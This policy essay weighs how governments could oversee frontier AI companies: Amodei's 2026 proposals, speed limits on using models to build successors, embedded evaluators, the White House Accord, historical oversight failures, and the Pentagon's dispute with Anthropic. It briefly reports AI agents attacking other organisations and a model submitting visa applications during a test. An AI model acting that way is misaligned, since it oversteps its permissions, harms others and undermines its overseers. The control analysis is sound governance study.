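Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a version of this system for AI in three essays in 2026. The June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for binding rules beyond requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. An independent tester would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block or reverse a release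 if the risk was unacceptable.

The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorised and inspected. Amodei wanted to limit the blocking power to the four dangers and protect companies from political favouritism. Anthropic's summary of the plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that Congress should not override state AI laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strong.

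Amodei modelled the plan on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to approve new aircraft designs. The comparison fails for internal use because, while an airliner in its hangar carries no passengers, an AI company can use an unreleased model to build a better one. Under the June plan, evidence of acceleration could help block a release, but Amodei did not ask for a power to stop the company from using the model in its own research.

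The FAA has also relied heavily on the companies it supervises. It let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. It grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people and after China and the European Union had grounded it.

By September Amodei was more worried. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

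1. Frontier AI companies admit embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not want to halt training.

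In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for frontier AI as a whole. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

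### How a speed limit would work

The speed limit would require a company to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as Parekh (2026) noted in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, citing Reuters.

The table shows how a wait would lengthen the time between a company's models. The cycle lengths are illustrative. The real delay would be shorter than shown, because the figures leave out any progress the company makes on the next model during the wait.

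| Cycle without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days | 180 days | 210 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| 10 days | 24 days | 70 days | 100 days |

A fixed wait before a new model can be used for research would slow AI development more the faster it was moving. A 90-day wait would make a 120-day cycle 75% longer, but a 10-day cycle ten times as long. Inspectors could also use the wait to examine the model, so delays in handing over evidence would matter less.

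The rule would need a careful definition of a new model. Companies keep improving their models with reinforcement learning and could describe a much more capable version as a mere update. Inspectors would also need to see records of internal use, because nobody outside the company could tell whether researchers had started using a model early.

Some people who share Amodei's worries think the plan is much too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. In November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated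 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

These critics want a longer stop, which does not require a different owner. A regulator with the right legal powers could enforce either a 90-day wait or a pause of several years.

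### Evaluators inside the companies

Any limit on internal work depends on someone checking what the company does. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

In 2026, an evaluator who worked at OpenAI but for a different employer might have taken internal safety warnings outside the company. People at OpenAI had raised the warnings months before its models attacked other organisations, and executives had dismissed them, according to a New York Times report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

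Both Anthropic and OpenAI now have embedded evaluators. Anthropic described its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* in October, and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November.

| | At Anthropic | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Each organisation works within an agreed scope |
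| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The organisations publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR's access at Anthropic looks broader, because an agreed scope can leave out the project where the danger appears. Anthropic gives its other outside evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has four organisations looking at its work, so a mistake by one matters less. METR works at both companies, so it might recognise a warning sign at one that it had seen at the other, if its agreements allow it to use what it learned.

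Redactions could be a serious problem for evidence of acceleration in particular. A figure for how much a new model speeds up research would be extremely useful to a government but also useful to competitors, so the company would have a plausible reason to remove it. One solution would be to send the full report to a regulator and publish only the redacted version, but neither company's arrangement is known to require that.

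### What the White House Accord requires

The US government has endorsed some of these ideas without making them law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new name for AI. The text fills about a page. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

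1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with them.

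The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. According to its text, laws or regulations might eventually make sense. The auditors report their findings to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers gives the government a right to see those findings or to order a stop.

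In early December the signatories agreed that each company would set up its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January. The companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January. These dates are voluntary too, and the audits themselves have no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

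The accord also leaves open who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that a company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them, or keep a major risk outside the scope of the audit. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but a company could indeed satisfy the accord with an audit that didn't cover acceleration.

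A White House task force now follows the companies' progress. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that its first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. The task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That could bring some evidence to officials sooner. But companies might not report a model that speeds up research as intended, because it has not misbehaved.

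### From an evaluator's desk to an enforceable order

Suppose a METR evaluator at Anthropic finds that an unreleased model has doubled the speed of the company's research, and that staff are already using it to build its successor. The table shows how US law in early December 2026 would apply to the evaluator's warning.

| Step | What is in place | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator sees the evidence | Anthropic's agreement with METR | Nothing that makes a company admit an evaluator |
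| The evaluator judges it dangerous | The company's own safety policy | Nothing that sets a limit on acceleration |
| The evaluator tells the government | METR's right to publish, subject to redactions | Nothing that requires the evaluator to tell an official |
| An official assesses the warning | Voluntary contacts with federal agencies | Nothing that requires an official to respond |
| An official orders a halt to training or internal use | Export controls, which can block a release | Nothing that clearly allows such an order |
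| A court enforces the order | Ordinary courts | Nothing to enforce without a valid order |

The federal review that Trump set up in June does not fill these gaps, because companies join it voluntarily and it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

California comes closest to a duty to report. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. AI models' efficiency at choosing experiments has recently doubled about that often. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but faster research alone doesn't count as one. The law also protects some employees who report serious dangers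 to the authorities, but the METR evaluator is not an Anthropic employee.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety policy. If Anthropic had promised to stop at a certain level of acceleration, the state could fine it for continuing past that level. But the company writes the policy and can change it, and $1 million is a tiny sum for a company worth more than $1 trillion.

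State law could still become more useful. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes state laws that prepare for AI auditors similar to financial accountants. Singer and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies SB 53 will also influence other governments.

Amodei's proposed law would fill several of the gaps. It would require companies to admit evaluators, test models for automated research and report serious incidents promptly. It would also let the government block releases and make companies wait before using new models for research. But it would not clearly let an official halt a training run already under way.

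Congress could add that power without buying shares. It could require evaluators to notify a named official within a day of seeing specified warning signs, and let that official order a temporary halt while experts investigated. A court could review the order afterwards. The official would need staff able to judge the evidence, but so would a state owner.

The hardest part would be choosing the signs of dangerous acceleration. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. In the model of biased advice, inspection is better than ownership only if the uncertainty inspectors leave does less harm than the owner's bias would. Giving inspectors the kind of access employees have should reduce that uncertainty, but it won't help much if nobody knows what dangerous acceleration looks like.

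### Karpf's objection

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the critic Dave Karpf argues that Amodei's comparison with banking leaves out the most important part. The government requires banks to let supervisors work inside them and can impose severe penalties, whereas AI evaluators work inside AI companies because the companies invited them. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

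He also doubts that evaluators would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, while one who earns the same will depend on people with a large stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

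Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but does not think it should determine the pace of AI. He writes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei's later promises of a 14-day wait and a training delay do not seem to have cost the company much. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced them, according to Parekh.

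This argument is strong against relying on the present evaluators, who can report a danger but cannot stop it, but much weaker against evaluators whom the law requires. Amodei has asked governments to make other frontier companies admit them. Karpf also complains that Amodei wants the law to impose practices Anthropic has already adopted, which could give the company an advantage over its competitors. Congress can avoid that by letting a regulator write the rules, and it can still use Amodei's ideas where they are good.

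Governments can also solve the problem of funding inspectors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises many American banks, pays its own examiners with fees it charges the banks. Federal law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving the agency before they can work for a bank they supervised. Paying 100 AI evaluators $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, a tiny fraction of the $6.4 trillion it would take to buy three frontier companies. The government still could not match the eight- and nine-figure offers that Karpf says the best engineers receive.

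But a supervisor with the legal power to act may not use it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks had. The supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses and had the authority to demand changes, but they moved too slowly. An AI regulator would need access to evidence and deadlines for acting on it. Certain warnings could also halt work automatically, so that an official would have to justify letting it continue.

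### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also wants the state to stay out of AI companies, but for different reasons. He sees competition as a way of discovering which ideas work. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and he doubts that officials would have picked them. He expects that if the government owned part of the industry, companies would work to please politicians instead of improving their products.

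Thierer's main example of political capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the board in the late 1970s, concluded that it protected existing airlines at the public's expense, and he helped abolish it. Kahn had argued earlier that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public's interest with that of the companies it depends on. Thierer also fears for free speech, citing the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war.

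But the airlines and broadcasters in these examples were private companies under government supervision, so Thierer's evidence counts against a regulator with a veto at least as much as against state ownership. He partly accepts this, since he objects to licensing and extensive review procedures as well as to government shareholdings. He would rely on broad taxes and regulations that apply to every industry.

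Amodei and Thierer would therefore both oppose a government takeover, but Thierer would probably oppose much of Amodei's law too. A regulator that could delay every new model might protect the largest companies, because they could best afford the delay and paperwork. Officials could also threaten to block a model because they disliked its political answers. Amodei's law is limited to four dangers, which is meant to prevent this, and a right of appeal to a court would also help.

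Supporters of a safety regulator have a good reply in the history of the airlines. When Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, it kept the FAA. Airlines became free to choose their routes and prices, but they still needed approval to fly a new type of aircraft. An AI regulator could likewise have power over dangerous training but not over prices, products or models' answers about politics.

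Thierer's alternative is less suited to recursive self-improvement, which he does not discuss. General laws on fraud, negligence or product safety mostly punish companies after they have hurt someone. The threat of large damages may make a company more careful, but a court cannot undo a loss of control over AI. Relying on these laws could leave time to learn from smaller accidents, and avoid much of the cost of inspections, if AI accelerates slowly. If it accelerates quickly, the government would need its inspectors and veto in place before the first serious accident.

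## Does ownership or a board seat bring the evidence to those who decide?

Supporters of state ownership and state directors assume that a government inside a company would see what the company's staff see. The four cases below provide some evidence on this. Governments held board seats at an American railway and a German carmaker, and the US government itself ran the space shuttle and the Navy's nuclear reactors, both dangerous technical programmes.

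### Government directors at the Union Pacific

In the 1860s the US government helped pay for the first railway across the American West by giving the Union Pacific Railroad land, and lending it bonds as it finished each stretch of track. To protect the public's interest, Congress provided in 1864 for five government-appointed directors to sit alongside 15 elected by the shareholders. At least one government director had to be on every committee. The government directors also sent reports to the secretary of the interior.

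Meanwhile, the men who controlled the railway also owned a construction company, Crédit Mobilier, and hired it to build the line at inflated prices. In August 1867 Oakes Ames, a congressman and large shareholder, took a contract to build 667 miles for about $47 million. He passed it to seven trustees, who divided the profits among Crédit Mobilier's shareholders. According to bookkeepers' figures in Davis's *The Union Pacific Railway* (1894), the railway paid $93.5 million in all for work that cost the builders $50.7 million. Much of the payment was in shares and bonds worth less than their face value, so a congressional committee put the real profit at about $23.4 million.

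One government director, James Brooks, almost certainly knew about the contracts. Brooks, a congressman from New York, joined the board in October 1867. That December he demanded Crédit Mobilier shares from the railway's vice-president and got 100 at face value, when insiders thought they were worth at least double. The law barred government directors from owning shares in the railway, so Brooks put his Crédit Mobilier shares in his son-in-law's name. He then got 50 more for $5,000, although they were worth three or four times as much. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Credit Mobilier Investigation* concluded in 1873 that he must have known about the contracts, and that they had passed "without the slightest opposition from him".

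The evidence had reached a state director, Brooks, who had strong reason to keep it from the state. He was one of five such directors, though, and the House committee was investigating bribes to congressmen, so its findings about him provide little evidence about the other four.

An honest director who read the accounts might also have missed the fraud. The law required buyers to pay cash for the railway's shares. Davis describes how the railway wrote the trustees cheques for construction, which the trustees handed straight back as payment for shares. Both sides then recorded cash transactions. A right to inspect the books is much less useful when the people who keep them want to mislead.

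Government inspectors did no better. They examined each section of the line before the railway received its bonds, but their job was to check that the track met the legal standard, and a railway could meet that standard and still be overpriced. AI inspectors who looked only for dangerous answers could likewise miss that a model was speeding up research.

The scheme came to light because the insiders quarrelled. Henry McComb, another investor, sued in 1868 for shares he said were his. Ames had written to him about placing shares with members of Congress "where it will do most good to us", and newspapers published the letters in 1872, three years after the railway opened. The House investigated, and censured Ames and Brooks in February 1873.

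### Lower Saxony at Volkswagen

The German state of Lower Saxony has a much stronger position at Volkswagen, where it holds a fifth of the votes, enough under a special law to block major decisions. In 2015 the state's premier, Stephan Weil, and its economy minister, Olaf Lies, sat on the 20-member supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the company's managers.

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road and showed that they were higher than in official tests. American regulators pressed the company for an explanation, and eventually made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without one. Volkswagen admitted the deception to them on 3 September 2015, more than a year after the study came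 out, Fox News reported. The regulators told the public on 18 September.

According to Fortune (2015), Lies said the supervisory board heard about the problem only just before the media did. Weil said the scandal had "completely surprised" the state's representatives. Volkswagen's *Topics discussed by the Supervisory Board* records that the board discussed the irregularities in detail on 25 September. Newspapers had reported them a week earlier.

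Both politicians had an obvious reason to deny knowing earlier. If they were telling the truth, the state got no useful warning from its two board seats and fifth of the votes. They could have asked about the researchers' study, which had been public for over a year, but they would have depended on Volkswagen's managers and engineers for an answer.

The state still struggled to get answers after the scandal broke. In January 2016 Weil gave the company three months to explain fully how the cheating had started, according to Fin24's *VW given deadline to come clean*. Volkswagen was then blaming a few rogue engineers. DW's *Lower Saxony premier says VW vetted Dieselgate speech* (2017) reported that Weil had earlier sent the company's chief lobbyist and lawyers a draft of his October 2015 speech on the fraud, before he gave it to the state parliament. A Volkswagen employee told a newspaper that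 the company "rewrote and watered down" the text. Weil dismissed as groundless the report that he had softened the speech at Volkswagen's request, according to The Star's *German state premier on defensive over close ties with VW* (2017).

The regulators were slow, having approved the cars since the 2009 models. But Volkswagen confessed once they had independent measurements and were able to threaten to keep its new cars off the market. An AI regulator with a veto over releases could put the same pressure on a company, but only if the company wanted to sell its model.

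### How the Challenger warning got lost

A couple of directors can easily be outsiders on their own board. That explanation fits the space shuttle less well, because NASA, the US space agency, owned the shuttles, employed many of the engineers and decided when to launch.

On 28 January 1986 NASA launched the shuttle Challenger after a freezing night. An O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets, failed, and all seven people on board died. NASA had known since 1982 that the shuttle could be destroyed if these seals failed. After one of them eroded on a flight in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, formally restricted later launches, then waived the restriction six times in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither Jesse Moore, the senior official responsible for launches, nor Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager below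 him, knew about the restriction or the waivers.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, discussed the weather with NASA managers by telephone. The forecast for launch time was about −3°C. The coldest seals on any previous flight had been about 12°C, and hot gas had leaked past some of them. The engineers advised NASA not to launch with seals colder than about 12°C.

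George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled but wouldn't recommend launching against the company's advice. Mulloy objected that the proposed limit might delay the launch until April. Thiokol's team then left the call to talk privately. A senior executive asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, the company's managers overruled their engineers and recommended a launch.

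Lund explained that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a flight was safe. That evening, he and his colleagues ended up trying to prove that it was unsafe, and they couldn't. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had photographs of the soot from the earlier cold flight but no figures for the chance of a failure. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that if they had proved that all the seals would fail, they would have been wrong, because five of them held. Staff at an AI company could face the same impossible demand to prove danger. A chart showing that research is speeding up can be a good reason to stop a training run, even if it doesn't prove that the run will end in disaster.

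Mulloy phoned Aldrich about 15 minutes after the meeting. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters, but Mulloy didn't mention the argument over the seals because he considered it settled at his own level. Early the next morning, he and his boss told William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre they worked for, that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. Lucas was outside the chain of command for launches and told neither Aldrich nor Moore. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts.

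A government programme had both the evidence and the authority to act on it, but no one made the phone call that would have brought the evidence to those who decided. No one had to lie that night for this to happen, though the commission also found that NASA had played down the problems with the joint in management briefings over the years. The full story came out only after the accident, when the president appointed investigators who could question everyone involved.

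The commission recommended an independent safety office, and NASA set one up within months. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the office's head had no direct authority and that safety staff still relied on other NASA programmes and centres for funding. NASA had also handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor in 1996 and lost many of its own technical experts.

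The board was investigating the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after foam had struck it during launch. Engineers had wanted photographs of the damage while it was in orbit, but managers decided they didn't need any. NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this was untrue in practice. A joint AI project that gave all its staff the right to stop a training run would need to make sure they could use that right without wrecking their careers.

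### Why Naval Reactors has done better

The strongest case for merging is Naval Reactors, which the US Navy and the Department of Energy run jointly. This one organisation develops the reactors for American submarines and aircraft carriers, trains their crews, sets their operating limits and can order a reactor shut down. By 2003 the Navy had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, but the board did not count either as a reactor accident.

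The board thought how people passed on bad news was part of the explanation. People at Naval Reactors can report a problem by several routes, so a single manager who thinks the matter is settled can't easily block the report. Leaders ask for minority opinions, and if there are none, management has to look for weaknesses itself. Contractors must put their advice in formal written reports that other experts have reviewed. By 2003, more than 5,000 of the programme's staff had taken its course on the Challenger accident.

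Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built the programme and ran it for more than three decades, took this to extremes. He read carbon copies of his staff's draft letters, and his representatives at shipyards and laboratories wrote to him directly. He also held a post at the Atomic Energy Commission, so he could deal with both government bodies involved. When he left in 1982, a presidential order gave later directors an eight-year term.

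Naval Reactors also separates safety decisions from operations. The fleet operates the ships and wants them at sea, while technical experts who aren't responsible for its schedule decide what is safe. The board called this separation crucial. At NASA, the programme manager had to balance safety, cost and the launch timetable. A government that merely took over an AI company would probably reproduce NASA's arrangement, because the same managers would be responsible for building better models and for deciding when the work had become too dangerous.

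### Which conditions made the difference

The table compares the people who were supposed to protect the public in each case. For Challenger, these were the most senior officials involved in the launch decision.

| | Union Pacific | Volkswagen | Challenger | Naval Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Track inspectors, but no known experts on the contracts | Relied on the company's engineers | Many, several levels below | Their own experts throughout the programme |
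| Reporting line | Brooks dealt directly with the insiders | Through company managers | Through managers who left out the warning | Several direct routes to the director |
| Personal authority to stop | None, with five votes in 20 | None, with two votes in 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Length of tenure | Brooks joined after the main contract | Permanent state seats, but ministers changed | No clear effect | At least eight years for the director |

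Authority to stop seems necessary but clearly isn't enough. NASA had engineers who understood the danger and officials who could have cancelled the launch, but the managers between them left out the warning. Direct reporting to those who decide has the best support. Technical staff matter too, because a warning is of little use to someone who can't judge it.

The evidence for long tenure is weaker. A long-serving director has time to learn the technology and find out whose reports to trust, and staff can't simply wait for a new boss. But long service can make an overseer too friendly with the companies. In 1985 the navy secretary censured Rickover for accepting gifts worth more than $67,000 from General Dynamics, which built submarines.

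Brooks, by contrast, knew enough but wanted the money, and no reporting line would have fixed that. Congress had banned government directors from owning railway shares to prevent this, but the ban did not mention shares in the construction company. Rules for state directors of AI companies would also have to cover suppliers, investment funds and relatives.

These four cases were chosen because they are famous, so they can't show how often state owners or directors miss a warning. Disasters lead to public inquiries, while a director who relays a worrying report leaves little record. But Challenger alone disproves the claim that an owner automatically sees what its staff see. Naval Reactors shows that a government can do much better, at least with reactors.

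With only one success, we also cannot tell how much each condition contributed. Naval Reactors had all four, along with cautious designs, strict training and decades of practice. Its safety record does not directly measure how well information reached the top. The Columbia board was looking for examples for NASA to copy, so it had little reason to dwell on the programme's faults.

Reactors are also easier to judge than AI research, where there is still no agreement on the signs of danger. Engineers can measure a reactor's temperature, pressure and radiation, and they agree on many of the safe limits.

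### What a state director or owner of an AI company would have

A lone state director would start with very little of what made Naval Reactors work. The director would mostly see what managers send, couldn't stop a training run, would normally have no engineers to interpret research records, and might serve only until the next shareholders' vote or change of government.

Senator Sanders's bill would help a little, because the commissioners who chose the state directors would have fixed terms. But the bill doesn't give state directors a technical staff or make the company's researchers report to them, though Congress could add both provisions.

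A state owner would have the authority to order a stop and the right to see every report. But the company's researchers would still report to the managers who ran it before the takeover, much as NASA's engineers reported to Mulloy's colleagues. Ministers and department heads often leave after a few years, too soon to learn the work as thoroughly as Rickover did.

To copy Naval Reactors, the government would have to build an office inside the company, with its own AI researchers who follow experiments as they happen and report to a single official with a long, fixed term. That official could halt a run, and would have no responsibility for release dates, revenue or keeping ahead of China. If the evidence was unclear, the company would have to show that continuing was safe, so that worried staff would not have to prove it was dangerous, as Lund did.

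A regulator with no ownership stake could do almost all of this if Congress gave it embedded researchers and a head with an eight-year term. But it might lack the understanding that comes from doing the work. People at Naval Reactors know the reactors well partly because they help develop them, whereas someone who only reviews other people's experiments may gradually fall behind.

The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force but doesn't build them, has found one way round this. Its engineers follow each rocket from the design stage, run their own laboratory tests and tell the Air Force in writing whether it is ready to launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that 2.9% of launches under this system failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The rockets and missions may have differed between the two groups, so the checks might not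 explain the whole gap. The checks also took a lot of people. Aerospace had about 2,200 technical staff in 2003, while METR has six people at Anthropic.

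## Would a government that owned the technology want to stop?

A government that owned an AI company might hear every warning and still not want to act on it. Public ownership could weaken the company's commercial motive to continue, though a state that collected dividends from AI would keep some of that motive. But governments also have armies and intelligence agencies, which want powerful AI for reasons unrelated to sales. In the earlier model of biased decision-makers, this military interest would be part of the owner's bias, s.

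Hegseth stated the military motive in a January 2026 memo to commanders, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend. He also listed testing and evaluation among the barriers the Pentagon was "blowing up", as Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticized the plan for measuring success by how fast the forces adopted AI and ignoring how well it worked.

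The memo covers the armed forces' use of AI, and a later defense secretary could withdraw it. Still, the department that wrote it would probably have a large say in any national AI project.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a person's involvement. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security risk. It cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

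That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

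The Pentagon's spokesman said that it had no interest in either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having the right to forbid them. Officials also claimed that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who handled the negotiations, wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working during an operation. Amodei denied that the company had raised any such concern.

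Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk, cutting it off from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Claude was then the only AI model in the military's classified systems. "We need them and we need them now," a defence official said in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

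Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Act. Rozenshtein had distinguished two orders the government might give under it. It could demand the same model without the contractual limits, which the Act's broad wording might allow. Or it could make Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, which would look more like ordering a new product and could violate the company's freedom of speech. A government that owned Anthropic could tell the company's staff to do either without invoking the Act.

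On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. He signed the formal label on 3 March under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

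### How matters stand now

Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label applies only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. But Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company sued in two courts, with opposite results.

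| Government measure | Effect | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Ended their use of Anthropic's technology | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked it in August |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Banned all business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it in August |
| Label under a 2010 procurement law | Shut Anthropic out of national security systems | Lin struck it down in August |
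| Label under a 2018 supply-chain law | Shuts Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain | An appeals court in Washington upheld it in September |

Lin ruled that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She noted that the company cannot see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. She also found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating a contract and were discussing work with the company on Mythos.

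In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges ruled against Anthropic. They wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, and they read the 2018 law as not requiring a bad motive. The third judge, Karen Henderson, would have limited the law to deliberate and deceptive acts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), she warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

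Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) judged on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree. The 2018 label stays in force in the meantime.

### What the dispute suggests about a state owner

The Pentagon had a serious argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) says that commanders face uncertainty if a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Many people would also rather have elected governments than companies decide how soldiers fight. No official is known to have asked Anthropic to train models faster, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about whether a government would want to stop AI development.

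That evidence suggests that a state owner would resist being told to stop. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. An independent safety office that could halt a training run would have such a veto. The Navy accepts one over its reactors, but it gets little from an unsafe reactor, whereas it might still find a risky AI model very useful.

The timing of a takeover could make this worse. The Cairo Review lists military dependence among the events that could push the United States towards state control, because a government that relies on AI for cyber operations or targeting will demand guaranteed access. The government would then be most likely to take over a company when stopping the company's work would harm the government most.

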